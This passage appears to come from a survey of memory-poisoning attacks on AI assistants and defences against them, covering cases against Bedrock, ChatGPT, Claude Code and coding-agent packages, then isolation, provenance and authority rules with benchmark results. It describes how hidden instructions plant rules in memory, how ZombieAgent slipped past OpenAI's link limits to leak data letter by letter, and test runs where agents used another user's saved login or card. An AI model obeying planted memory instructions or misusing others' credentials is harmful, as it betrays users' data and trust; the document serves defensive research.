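Rehberger's attacks made the assistant save a memory during the conversation. *When AI Remembers Too Much*, published in October 2025 by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, instead describes an attack on the summary that an agent writes afterwards.

The researchers built a travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for developers. When a session ends, a language model summarises it, and the service adds the summary to the agent's standing instructions in later sessions. Developers can keep these summaries for up to a year. Unlike AWS's standard process for extracting facts, this summariser also receives the text of any web page the agent has opened. Its default instructions are never to forget any detail, which helps an attacker.

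The test page listed national parks and their nearest airports. Its hidden text imitated the markers that separate the conversation from the summariser's instructions, so the model treated the attacker's text as part of its own instructions. The user saw nothing odd while the assistant discussed the page. After the session, the summariser copied the attacker's instructions into memory under an invented heading, "validation goal". When the user returned several days later to book a trip, the assistant made the booking and silently sent the details to the attacker's server.

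Unit 42 tested a commercial platform rather than an assistant with real customers. It left Amazon's filter for prompt attacks switched off and gave the assistant a tool that could open the attacker's web address. Amazon replied that its existing protections would stop the attack. Unit 42 agrees that they can and does not consider the attack a flaw in Bedrock, but it reports no test with the protections on. Unit 42 gave each user a separate memory, so the attack could harm only the person who had opened the page.

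### ZombieAgent

By 2025, ChatGPT could connect to a user's email and files, and OpenAI had added rules to keep attackers from combining these connections with memory. Once a chat had used a connected service, it could no longer use memory, and ChatGPT would not open an attacker's web address stored in memory. In January 2026, the security company Radware described a way around both rules.

In Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the victim shares a file with ChatGPT, and hidden instructions in the file add two rules to ChatGPT's memory. One is to read a certain email from the attacker whenever the user sends a message, and follow the instructions in it. The other is to save any sensitive information the user shares. OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT from using memory after it used a connected service, but not the reverse, so ChatGPT could read the rule in memory and then open the email. The email contained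 web addresses that ChatGPT would have refused to open from memory.

The email supplied a separate web address for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT leaked information by opening the addresses in the order that spelled it out. The memory entry only pointed to an email, so an attacker could probably change the instructions by sending a new email, without altering the memory again. Radware also altered a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice.

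Radware reported the problem on 26 September 2025 and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, nearly 12 weeks later. Radware reports a 100 per cent success rate for one version of the attack but doesn't give the number of attempts. According to a summary on the news aggregator Particle.news, OpenAI responded by limiting which links from emails the agent could open.

Like the 2024 fix, this blocks one route for data to leave. It doesn't prevent harm from a false medical history, because that harm reaches the user in an ordinary answer. Nor does it prevent biased product recommendations, which the best-documented real-world attackers have tried to produce.

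### Companies that plant their own names

*Manipulating AI memory for profit* (Microsoft, 2026) describes companies that put a "Summarize with AI" button on their websites. The button opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request asks for a summary of the page, but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft calls this AI Recommendation Poisoning.

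Over 60 days, its researchers examined links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. One of the companies sold security products. An education service wanted assistants to treat it as a trusted source for citations, and a financial blog wanted to be their first choice on cryptocurrency. The most aggressive requests inserted complete marketing copy, including product features and selling points.

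All the senders were real businesses, not criminal groups. They needed little technical skill because free tools such as CiteMET provide ready-made code for the buttons. Promoters advertise these tools as a way to "build presence in AI memory". Microsoft warns that an assistant that treats a website as reliable may also treat strangers' comments on that site as reliable.

Unlike the hidden text in the demonstrations, these requests arrive as the user's own message, so a defence that separates the user's instructions from outside content would mistake them for the user's instructions. The user can see the full address by hovering over the button, but few people are likely to check.

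Microsoft did not measure any effect on users. Its 50 cases are different wordings, each of which could appear in one email or a million. For an email to bias a purchase, someone has to click, the assistant has to save the preference, retrieve it later and follow it, and the user has to take the advice. Microsoft says only that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours reported in its own assistant, Copilot. Its story of a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier after clicking a button is hypothetical. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, report that about 98 per cent of their attacks entered memory and about 60 per cent later took effect, but nobody has published such rates for real-world attacks.

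The number of companies involved is also uncertain. Microsoft offers its customers a search for emailed links that open an assistant and contain words such as "remember", "trusted" or "cite". If its researchers used a similar search, they would have missed links that nobody had emailed, as well as requests that state a falsehood without such words, for example that a company's coffee grinders last the longest. Another search in the report finds users who clicked on such links, so Microsoft could have counted clicks among customers who record them, but it gives no figure.

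### Planted preferences and paid reviews

Like the Amazon sellers who paid for reviews, these companies wanted to win customers by looking better than they were. In every request that Microsoft quotes, the company behind it praises itself, which is a form of ballot stuffing. Microsoft quotes no examples of bad-mouthing, although the hotel study found evidence of both. Perhaps companies are reluctant to slander a rival in a link that leads back to their own website.

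Planting a preference in an assistant's memory is cheaper than buying reviews. An Amazon seller had to compensate every reviewer, while a company can install a plugin once and have visitors plant the preference by clicking. Each click affects only the memory of the assistant it opens, though, while a paid review can influence every shopper who sees it. But if a company's assistant uses a shared memory store, one salesperson's click could bias what it recommends to the whole team.

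Paid reviews also leave public traces in ratings and sales ranks, but an assistant's recommendations are private, and the user may assume the assistant has compared the alternatives. To measure the effect, researchers could click the buttons from only some test accounts, ask every account the same shopping questions over several weeks, and compare the answers.

### Poisoned software for coding assistants

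Coding assistants often keep their memory in plain text files on a developer's computer, where any program the developer runs can change them. Cisco demonstrated an attack on these files in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, in research published by April 2026. The developer asks the assistant to set up a downloaded project, and it offers to install the code packages the project needs. If the developer agrees, a malicious package runs commands during installation that overwrite the memory files of every project on the computer. It also changes a setting so that turning off automatic memory has no effect.

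Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of its memory files into its basic instructions. Cisco's researchers first planted a harmless command to begin every reply with a certain phrase, and the assistant obeyed on every prompt. They then planted a more dangerous memory and asked where to store a secret access key. The assistant told them to put it directly in the program's source code, where others could find it, and gave no warning.

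Anthropic responded by removing users' memories from the basic instructions, which gives the memories less authority. It also argued that programs running under the user's account may legitimately change memory, and that users are responsible for checking what they install. An attacker who can run commands on the computer can steal the key directly, but with poisoned memory, the assistant may also keep giving bad advice after the developer has deleted the package.

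Criminals have since used similar methods, although most published cases involve files other than memory. The closest matches are in "skills", add-ons for OpenClaw. In February 2026, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal (2026) listed "memory implant" among the techniques found in them. *ClawdPwned*, a security audit of 2,556 public skills, judged 49 to be probably malicious, including one that puts an attacker's content into the agent's memory. A malicious skill in a public collection is evidence of intent, but it doesn't show how many people installed the skill or what happened to them.

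Other attackers plant instruction files, which developers normally write to tell a coding assistant how to work on a project. Expert Insights' *TrapDoor Crypto Stealer Targets AI Developers in Coordinated Campaign* (2026) reports on more than 34 malicious packages that added invisible text to such files. The text was meant to make the coding assistants Claude Code and Cursor search for information to steal.

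Some of this software spreads by itself. On 30 April 2026, the security company Upwind found that someone had compromised the official package for connecting programs to the customer-service platform Intercom. The malicious version copied itself into other projects and added files disguised as Claude configuration. WorkOS's *The npm worm that installs itself into your coding agent* (2026) describes a similar attack in August. It began when someone took over the account behind a family of packages called keyv, and it changed the settings of coding tools so that opening an infected project ran the attacker's program.

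In October 2026, Forever Security reported that it had stopped a customer's coding agent from installing a known malicious package. The agent was following an instruction file in the customer's Downloads folder. Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* presents it as dropped by a website, and the company showed that a website could save such a file without the user clicking anything. The company also says that about half of its customers run a coding agent in their Downloads folder, which is a measure of exposure rather than of actual attacks.

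Instruction files resemble long-term memory because the assistant reads them again in later sessions. But in these cases malware wrote the files, so a filter on what an agent saves to memory would not have inspected them. The changed settings in the keyv attack are even less like memory poisoning, because they start a program whether or not the language model follows any instructions.

However, these attacks can also spread to other people, as attacks on shared memory do. Developers on a team usually work on copies of the same project. If a malicious package changes the instruction file in one copy, and that change enters the shared project, the change can affect every colleague's assistant.

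### OWASP's category

OWASP, a community of security experts that publishes widely used lists of software risks, released a list of the ten most critical risks for AI agents in December 2025. OWASP (2025) says it developed the list with more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners. The sixth entry, ASI06, is "Memory & Context Poisoning".

A Cisco researcher who co-leads the entry explains it in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), mainly through the Claude Code demonstration. The researcher argues that memory needs the same scrutiny as passwords and running programs because the agent keeps trusting what it has stored.

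ASI06 is broader than memory poisoning as defined here. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* also applies it to collections of reference documents and the context of the current conversation. *OWASP ASI06*, from the security company PointGuard AI, includes cases where one customer's stored data leaks into another's, which can happen without an attacker. A count of ASI06 incidents would therefore combine several problems that need different defences.

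Microsoft uses a narrower category from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that treats memory poisoning as a form of context poisoning. Such categories help companies describe an attack consistently and decide what to test. They reflect experts' judgment of what is possible and serious, so an attack on OWASP's list may not be common.

### The missing numbers

Nobody has published a rate of successful memory poisoning among the users of a deployed assistant. In November 2026, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) still introduced the problem to business readers as something researchers were warning about.

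Databases of AI incidents do not fill the gap, because their entries can overstate what happened. The summaries in the OECD's incident monitor are partly AI-generated. Its entry *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) gives the number of companies as over 50, apparently by counting the 50 requests instead of the 31 companies that made them. Another, *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), states that data theft had already occurred, but Radware's account describes only its own demonstrations, and there is no evidence of a real theft.

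Cases of one customer harming another through a shared memory are even harder to find. The attacks on ChatGPT, Gemini and Bedrock each affected one person's memory, and so do Microsoft's buttons when they open a personal assistant. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), the Cisco researcher Idan Habler explains how one poisoned memory can spread between users. But Cisco's own account of the Claude Code attack only shows it spreading between projects and sessions on one computer, and mentions effects on other team members only as a possibility.

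Such cases may be rare because few companies let strangers write to a memory that others use, or because attackers have easier ways to make money. Victims may also fail to recognise an attack, since a false note that a grinder has been discontinued would show up only as slightly lower sales.

The people who publish accounts of attacks often gain from them. Radware, Forever Security and the owner of Unit 42 all sell protection for AI systems, and Unit 42's article recommends several of its owner's products. Forcepoint, another security company, published a threat model for memory poisoning, which the general technology site TechRadar covered in August 2026 in *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*. This commercial interest favours publishing dramatic attacks over ordinary ones, and successes over failed attempts. It does not make the demonstrations false, and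 the assistants' vendors confirmed several of them by changing their products.

The companies that run assistants have the opposite incentive, because publishing their records would reveal to customers that the product had misled them. Those records could show how often a planted memory came back and whether the agent acted on it. Companies often have a legal duty to notify someone when personal data is stolen, but usually not when a recommendation is biased, so they can most easily keep quiet about the kind of poisoning that businesses are known to attempt.

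## Keeping users' memories apart

The attacks on ChatGPT, Gemini and Amazon Bedrock each harmed only the person whose memory it poisoned, because the agent did not use that memory when serving anyone else. Isolation makes this separation a rule by letting the agent retrieve only entries that the person it is serving is allowed to see.

### Where to put the barrier

The simplest arrangement is a separate store for each user, so that a search for one person never touches another person's entries. *RedMem-Store* (2026), which covers the memory service of the social media platform RedNote, points out that each store needs its own indexes, change log and settings. This overhead becomes large for RedNote, which has to manage memories for 400 million users.

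The alternative is to pool everyone's entries, label each with its owner and use only those that belong to the current user. If this filter runs after the search instead of before it, the assistant can miss relevant entries. Suppose the coffee company's assistant retrieves the five entries nearest to a request and then drops those that belong to other people. If all five belong to others, nothing is left, even if the user's own note ranked sixth.

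Filtering first avoids this problem. An entry's rank is one plus the number of entries that score higher, and removing other people's entries can't increase that number. *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (2026) limits this guarantee to cases where every entry has a label from a trusted source, such as the account someone logged in with, rather than one guessed from the text.

An attacker can also exploit a late filter by filling the store with notes that resemble a common question, so that they take the first five places. The filter removes these notes before the victim sees a false one, but they have already crowded out the victim's own notes, which the assistant then can't use.

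Developers can easily believe that memory searches are filtered when they aren't. *Cross-agent memory sharing*, part of the documentation from the database company Neo4j, warns that storing an owner's name with an entry does not make every search check it. One of Neo4j's search functions accepts a session identifier but does not use it to filter results by conversation.

A company can also check entries just before they enter the context, whatever route they took. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), Liu tested such a rule in 79 invented scenarios and found no forbidden entries in the context. The comparison systems had no such rule and included forbidden entries by design, so the test mainly confirms that the check works. Liu also proved that the rule fails closed, meaning it leaves an entry out if it cannot establish that the audience may see it.

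Finally, a company that wants to share some memories between users needs a rule for promotion, the step that turns a private entry into one that other people can retrieve.

### A condition for retrieval

Lin and colleagues call their requirement principal-scoped retrieval, where a principal is whoever is asking. Each entry $m$ has a scope, the set of principals currently allowed to retrieve it. For every query $q$ and every principal $\pi$, the search $R$ must satisfy

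$$R(q,\pi,M_t)\subseteq\{m\in M_t:\pi\in\mathrm{scope}(m)\}.$$

The search may return only entries whose scope includes the person asking. Suppose the coffee company's store has four entries and two users. Priya is a salesperson, and Tom is a customer who secretly works for a competitor.

| Entry | Written in a session with | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hotels want grinder quotes split into two parts | Priya | Priya |
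| 2. The showroom closes at four on Fridays | Priya | Priya, Tom |
| 3. Tom's café takes deliveries at the back door | Tom | Tom |
| 4. The supplier has discontinued its best-selling grinder | Tom | Tom |

Priya asks the assistant for a quote for that grinder. A search of the whole store for the two nearest entries would probably return entries 4 and 1, which breaks the condition because Priya is outside the scope of entry 4. A search that meets the condition can return only entries 1 and 2 for Priya, and only entries 2, 3 and 4 for Tom. Tom's false note can then mislead the assistant only when it is serving Tom.

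The condition covers only who may read an entry. If someone added Priya to the scope of entry 4, the search could return it to her and still meet the condition, even if the entry were false. A search that never returned anything would meet it too, so Lin and colleagues also require the agent to do a minimum amount of useful work, set in advance and above what it achieves with its memory switched off.

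The condition covers entries as they leave the store, before the agent combines them. Summaries need a separate check on everything that went into them. If an overnight process merged entries 1 and 4 into one note, a cautious rule would let only people in both scopes read it, and nobody is in both. Under the same rule, only Priya could read a summary of entries 1 and 2.

### Three checks and two bugs

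In *MemLeak* (2026), Mudgal and colleagues studied pooled stores in which one user's search returned another user's entries. Using synthetic users, they tested three remedies: dividing the store by user, filtering by owner during the search, and checking who owned the results before the agent used them. According to Lin and colleagues, each could block the disclosure on its own. The experiments concern leaks of private information, but the same remedies would stop a false note like Tom's, because it would have to take the same path to reach Priya.

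A company could use two of these checks in case one fails, which helps if they fail for different reasons but not if both rely on the same wrong label. *Entity-Collision* (2026) documents such a labeling error in a memory system's own code. When a user called Alice mentioned a meeting, the system saved her message under her name. A later step extracted the fact about the meeting and saved it without an owner, so the system treated it as memory for everyone. An owner filter and a check on the results would both have let the fact through. The developers fixed the error with one line of code before it affected any outside user.

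The bug made a private fact available to every user without anyone deciding to share it. An attacker could benefit from such a bug without knowing about it, because a false statement in an ordinary conversation would spread in the same way.

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports a different failure in a running service. The service divided each customer's agents into groups, called fleets, and only agents with a trust level of 2 or more were supposed to read another fleet's records. An agent with a trust level of 1 obtained a record from another fleet by requesting it by ID number. The service had identified the agent, but the code for such requests checked only that the record belonged to the same customer. After a repair on 31 May 2026, all 36 further attempts failed.

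### Access rights that change

Employees change jobs and companies withdraw access to databases, so a scope fixed when an entry is written can soon be wrong. *Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that determines who can read an entry at each request. Entries are either private, visible only to the user they came from, or shared. Each has a permanent record of when it was created, who contributed it, which agents produced it and which resources, such as databases or tools, they used.

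Two networks record current rights. One links users to the agents they may use, and the other links agents to the resources they may open. When agent $a$ serves user $u$ at time $t$, it can draw on

$$\mathcal{M}(u,a,t)=\{m:\mathcal{A}(m)\subseteq\mathcal{A}(u,t)\ \text{and}\ \mathcal{R}(m)\subseteq\mathcal{R}(a,t)\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{A}(m)$ and $\mathcal{R}(m)$ are the agents and resources used to create the entry, $\mathcal{A}(u,t)$ is the set of agents the user may use, and $\mathcal{R}(a,t)$ is the set of resources the agent may open. The formula does not include which user contributed the entry, so the rule for private entries must also apply.

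Suppose the coffee company's quoting agent looks up a hotel chain's discount in the accounts database and saves it to shared memory as a note. If the company later withdraws the agent's access to that database, the agent can no longer read the note either, because $\mathcal{R}(m)$ includes the database. Nobody has to find or edit the note, and the agent can read it again if the company restores access.

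This design protects secrets much better than it protects against poisoning. If Tom tells the assistant that the grinder has been discontinued, the agent records the claim without opening a database, so $\mathcal{R}(m)$ is empty. Because the empty set is a subset of every set, the note passes the resource test for every user if it is shared. A fact that an agent has checked against the supplier's records therefore faces a stricter test than a rumour. A company could reverse this by refusing to share entries with an empty $\mathcal{R}(m)$, but it would then also exclude the café owner's true note about her street.

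Some access rules also depend on what a person wants to know. In the medical part of *GATEMEM* (2026), a benchmark for shared memory, a relative may learn the time of a patient's appointment but not the test results. The benchmark has 91 long histories, with an average of 13 people each, and 2,218 test questions about useful answers, access limits and requests to forget something. None of the methods tested did well on all three. Putting the whole history in the context often gave the best overall score but took a lot of processing. Methods based on retrieval needed less, but still disclosed information to people not entitled to it. These methods left at least part of the decision to a language model, which is less dependable than a filter but can apply rules that a simple owner label cannot express.

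### What an owner's name changes

If another person's entry gets past the barrier, the agent may still notice that it is someone else's. *Whose Credential Is It?* tested this with passwords in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users. The researchers put 763 past logins from all users into one store and retrieved five notes for each of 414 tasks. For 84.7 per cent of the apps the tasks required, the notes included another user's login. The figure ranged from 28.9 to 99.6 per cent across 54 versions of the store and search. Only dividing the store by user reduced it to zero.

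The agents rarely used these logins. DeepSeek's model never acted in another person's account in 60 tasks when the notes described earlier sessions, and did so in three when the notes were worded as facts about the current user.

The researchers then deliberately created a risky case by replacing one of the user's own logins with another person's. They gave seven models the same 35 tasks and varied only the wording of the memory. The "record" wording presents the logins as the user's own and says they can be used directly. The table shows the number of runs, out of 35, in which the agent acted in the other person's account.

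| Model | Record, no owner | Record, owner in a tag at the end | Past session, no owner | Past session, owner named in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 31 | 23 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31 | 28 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 33 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 30 | 28 | 18 | 0 |

The last two columns differ only in the owner's name. Including an earlier set of tasks on two of the models, naming the owner cut misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. A tag at the end of the line was much less reliable. In one run, DeepSeek's model bought earbuds with the other person's saved card despite the tag, and the task passed AppWorld's own checks. Adding an instruction to use only the requester's logins also helped less than naming the owner, and reduced Sonnet's misuse only from 31 runs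 to 25.

These rates come from a test built to provoke mistakes. DeepSeek's model and Sonnet each misused the other person's login in 31 runs. When the researchers put the user's own login back beside it, DeepSeek's model did so in one run and Sonnet in none.

Nobody in the experiment was trying to deceive the agent, but an attacker might write a false owner's name. When the memory wrongly named the requester as the owner, the two models used the other person's login in 13 and 19 of 35 runs with the past-session wording, and in 32 and 30 of 35 when the record began with the owner's name. The login system therefore has to supply the name. A language model that tried to identify the owners of unlabelled notes succeeded for 69 per cent of the notes, but for none whose owner had a phone number as a username.

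A name may help less with business facts. The agent can see that Norman's password is wrong for Denise, but a note that begins "Tom said the grinder has been discontinued" could be just as true for Priya as for Tom, so the agent would need a reason to distrust Tom before discounting it.

### Poison in a user's own documents

Isolation blocks both MINJA and accidental contamination, because each depends on one user's session retrieving an entry created in another user's session. But if Priya asks the assistant to summarise a poisoned brochure, the false claim enters her own store recorded as hers, so every ownership check will let it through.

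Even so, isolation limits how far such a claim can spread. In the earlier example of ten salespeople who each open the brochure, a shared memory would expose 5.8 of them on average, while private memories would expose 0.83. With private memories, an attacker has to succeed against each person separately, though the assistants can still infect one another through files their users exchange.

Private stores may also make each person easier to mislead, because only that person's honest notes can crowd out a false one, and a new salesperson has almost none. If the team had shared a store, an experienced colleague's note that the grinder is still available might have appeared next to the false one.

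### What a company gives up

If each user's memory were strictly private, the assistant could not use the café owner's note about her street when a salesperson booked a delivery. Each employee would also have to teach it about every supplier, customer and workaround.

*PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for agents that serve several users, measures both the benefits and the privacy risks of memory. With private and shared memory together, agents in a decentralised system completed 14.2 to 24.9 percentage points more of their work than with no memory. Visibility violations, in which information reached people who should not see it, rose from 14.9–28 per cent to 35.6–50 per cent, depending on how strongly the instructions stressed privacy. The gain in completed work probably overstates how much would be lost by keeping users' memories apart, since agents with only private memory would keep some of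 it. A fairer test would compare agents with only private memory to agents with both kinds on the same tasks.

In the password study, a filter that kept only notes attributed to the requester reduced misuse with DeepSeek's model from 35 of 60 runs to none, but left the memory empty in 44 to 48 of the tasks. The filter ran after the search, and most of the notes found belonged to other people. Much of this loss may come from the order of the steps, because searching only the requester's notes would have recovered any that ranked too low. When memories held only the user's own logins, the past-session wording that named the owner lowered success by three to five tasks per model. However, AppWorld always lets an agent look up the right password, so memory could contribute little there.

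### From private to shared

Most companies will want a compromise in which entries start out private and some are later shared. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that access control does not determine which entries should be shared. An entry that passes every permission check may still be one that a whole organisation should not rely on.

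Some designs let software decide which memories to share. *AIM* (2026) classifies each memory as private or shared and enforces the result in the search index. This helps keep a medical appointment out of the team's memory, but the false note about the grinder contains nothing personal, so even a perfectly accurate privacy classifier would mark it as suitable for sharing.

It is hard to tell from an entry's subject whether it is private, because the same kind of fact may be private for one person and not for another. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) gives each simulated user a set of personal facts and uses survey answers to decide which ones that user considers private. It hides the facts in files with dull names, such as a half-completed loan application called "form", and checks whether the facts turn up in another user's memory. Researchers could adapt this test to poisoning by planting a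 false business fact and tracking which memory stores it reaches.

The same information can also be both useful and sensitive. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learns one scientist's preferred settings for crystallography experiments and adds them to the research group's playbook. The settings could save colleagues time, but they may reveal what the scientist is working on before the work is published.

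Other designs share memory only when a person deliberately publishes it. In *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026), colleagues share a saved workspace containing task descriptions, program code and settings, but no conversations. Owners control the workspace, stewards can edit it, and viewers can use it with their own data but not change it. An attacker with a viewer's account could therefore read the shared memory, but could poison it only by deceiving an owner or steward, or by poisoning private work that one of them later publishes.

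The group receiving an entry can also apply its own test. Lin and colleagues describe Zep Agent Skills, which lets one group publish a procedure to another. The record of past runs shows why the first group's agent learned the procedure, but the second group still decides whether its own users may run it. For example, a refund procedure suited to managers might be wrong for trainees.

### Counting endorsements

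Fake accounts do little to help an attacker when each user's memory is private. If Tom opens 1,000 accounts, he gets 1,000 memories that only he will use. He could still pose as several independent websites and hope that Priya's assistant reads more than one of them, but extra accounts with the coffee company wouldn't help him do that.

A promotion rule that counts endorsements makes those accounts useful again. If an entry is shared once three customers confirm it, Tom needs only three accounts to put his note in front of the whole sales team, however large it is. Douceur showed that a system without a central authority can do very little to stop one person from opening several accounts.

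The same rule holds back many true notes. If one in twenty people who know a fact mention it to the assistant, about 60 people have to know it before the assistant can expect three confirmations. Hardly anyone apart from the café owner and her staff knows or cares when vans can enter her street, so her note would stay private. If the threshold were raised to ten, Tom would need seven more accounts, but about 200 people would have to know a fact before the assistant could expect enough confirmations. The rule therefore works worst on obscure subjects, where there are also the fewest honest notes to compete with a false one.

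PerMIT, a system that Lin and colleagues describe, avoids some of this by having users confirm an exact value for a given tool, such as one bank account number for payments. A computer-checked proof covers the integrity of actions for a single user. Extending the proof to community endorsements requires further assumptions about probability. If these include a limit on the share of dishonest endorsers, an attacker could exceed that limit by opening free accounts.

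The coffee company could count endorsements only from staff, since it knows who they are and gives each one a single login. Tom would then have to persuade three employees, while just one interested salesperson could put the café owner's note forward. But staff can share a mistake. Three managers who all leave small orders out of their sales reports might sincerely endorse that as the way to add up sales. Employees also can't judge a claim about a supplier from its wording alone. A manager who sees only "the grinder has been discontinued" may well approve it, but one who sees that it came from a customer's chat would probably ring the supplier first.

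## Recording where each memory came from

A manager can make that decision only if the note still records where it came from. Agents often lose this information when they write memories, and most provenance systems aim to preserve it.

### What a record contains

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, describe a memory system that attaches a signed record to every entry. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and it no longer matches if anyone alters the entry. This is how the main fields might look for the café owner's note about her street, with a version number of the kind that Lin and colleagues require:

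| Field | What it holds | The café owner's note |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The person, agent, tool or website behind the content | Café owner's account, website chat |
| Time | When the agent saved the entry | 3 March, 10:14 |
| Parents | The messages and entries the agent drew on | Her message about the street |
| Version | Which edit of the entry this is | 1 |
| Signature | Evidence of who wrote the entry and that nobody has changed it | Code made with the assistant's key |

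MemLineage also adds each entry to a log that only grows. Deleting an entry adds a marker to the log and leaves the original line in place, so an intruder cannot quietly remove the evidence.

Lin and colleagues require that an auditor be able to trace any entry back, through every summary and merger, to the event that first put its content into memory. Few systems try to meet this demanding standard. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026) claims that no current agent memory system tracks how it derived a stored result, but this overlooks MemLineage. The paper's own derivation records multiply storage by four to eight.

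### From a web page to a team policy

Suppose a fraudster publishes an article about the coffee company's best-selling grinder that includes a false statement about where dealers should pay their deposits. Priya, the salesperson from the earlier example, asks the assistant to summarise the article. The assistant saves a note about it, and an overnight process tidies the sales team's shared notes.

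| Stage | Text | Recorded source | Recorded parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article | "Some dealers now pay deposits into the account ending 4417" | Outside website | – |
| Note from Priya's session | "Deposits for the grinder go to the account ending 4417" | Assistant | None |
| Overnight rewrite | "Team policy: pay grinder deposits into the account ending 4417" | Assistant | Priya's note, at best |

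Three weeks later, a colleague in the finance team asks the assistant to prepare a deposit, and the assistant retrieves the policy. The claim has become firmer at each stage, but the assistant dropped the record of its source when it wrote the first note in its own words. Even if the overnight process kept perfect records, they would trace the policy back only to that note.

A signature would not help, because the assistant really did write the policy. Ouyang and Hou show this in a scripted test with two sessions. In the first, an agent summarises a vendor's document and saves the summary under the user's name. In the second, it retrieves only the summary and proposes to send an email. A system that checks only signatures finds a trusted entry with no parents and allows the email. MemLineage still has the link to the vendor's document and blocks the email.

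The false claim can be ordinary. In one of the attacks by Torres et al., an outsider sends an email claiming that a colleague's address has changed. The agent stores the new address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, the message goes to the attacker.

### Three ways to launder a claim

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) uses "laundering" for any step that hides an entry's untrusted origin but leaves its effect intact. Summarising is one such step, and passing the claim through a tool that the company trusts is another. If the assistant copies the account number into the supplier's file in the accounts database, a later lookup will return it as an official record, which will seem to confirm the article. An attacker can also fake corroboration, for example by publishing the number on three websites so that the assistant finds three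 sources giving the same number.

Manufactured corroboration is a form of ballot stuffing. Attacks that use summaries or tool lookups need only one report. The summary or lookup replaces the stranger's name on that report with one the company trusts, as if a rating site had reprinted a seller's advertisement as an editor's review. Limiting each person to one vote would stop the three websites from counting as separate sources if the company could tell that they had the same owner, but it wouldn't stop a single article that the assistant had summarised.

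### Limiting authority to an entry's origin

Louck's system, TMA-NM, decides what an agent may do with an entry from the channel through which its content arrived. Content from outside cannot justify a consequential action, such as making a payment, changing a setting or sending out data. Input from the user or a trusted tool can. The agent's own notes fall in between and can inform an answer. Laundering must never raise an entry's authority:

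$$D(\tau(x))\sqsubseteq D(x),$$

where $D(x)$ is the authority of entry $x$, $\tau$ is any series of laundering steps, and $\sqsubseteq$ means "no higher than".

To enforce this, TMA-NM gives a note the lowest authority among the sources the agent used to write it, and treats a tool's output the same way if any of the tool's inputs were untrusted. However often the assistant rewrites the article's account number, it cannot use the number for a payment unless two independent trusted sources confirm it, such as the company's supplier register and the bank, or the user approves that exact payment. The approval works once, for one recipient and one amount.

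Louck tested the rule with a model checker, a program that explores every state a small model can reach. The model had three memory slots and at most two sessions, and it required two confirmations. None of its 3,270 reachable states broke the rule. When the model evaluated entries by their content or derivation links instead, the checker found a short route to a violation, in which the agent stores an untrusted claim, paraphrases it and then acts on it. The checker also found a violation when the model did not fix an entry's origin at the moment the entry was written.

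For larger systems, Louck used the checker to show that no single step can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one, and argued by hand that this holds for any number of entries and sessions. There is no complete machine-checked proof for the general case yet. Louck's proof also assumes the labels are correct, so it cannot show that a company's software will label every entry correctly.

A benchmark with eight language models compared several defences. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's action. The direct attack and each of the three laundering routes had 192 runs.

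| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack, average of three routes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Scores based on content | 0% | 68% |
| Derivation links | 0% | 47% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% |

All four let through every legitimate action that had enough trusted confirmations. TMA-NM's zeros follow from its rule, because the benchmark supplied the correct labels. A smaller test, in which Louck let the attacker take over trusted sources, is more informative. One compromised source was not enough to get an action through, but two independent ones succeeded in 67 per cent of runs. Two sources that shared an upstream data supplier succeeded at the same rate, unless the system knew about the connection and counted them as one. Requiring three confirmations stopped an attacker who controlled two independent sources.

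Somebody therefore has to decide which sources are independent, and Louck acknowledges relying on the kind of central authority that Douceur described. The coffee company can decide this for its bank and its supplier register, but nobody has measured how often a routine payment is backed by two independent sources. When one isn't, an employee has to approve the payment by hand.

TMA-NM also does not stop untrusted content from influencing ordinary answers. The false note that a supplier has discontinued its grinder does not trigger a payment, so the assistant could still repeat it to Priya, though with its source attached. The companies that plant their own names in assistants' memories want this kind of influence.

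### When derivation links fade

MemLineage also follows a claim through its descendants, but lets an operator ignore weak links. Each entry has a trust level from 0 for trusted to 3 for outside content, and each link from a parent $p$ to a new entry $c$ has a weight $w(p,c)$ for how much the parent contributed. The new entry takes the worst level among its strongly linked parents:

$$\mathrm{trust}(c)=\max_{p\,:\,w(p,c)>\tau}\mathrm{trust}(p).$$

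Here $\tau$ is the threshold for a strong link. Before a sensitive action such as a payment, a gate checks the memory entries the action relies on and blocks the action if any of them traces back to outside content through strong links.

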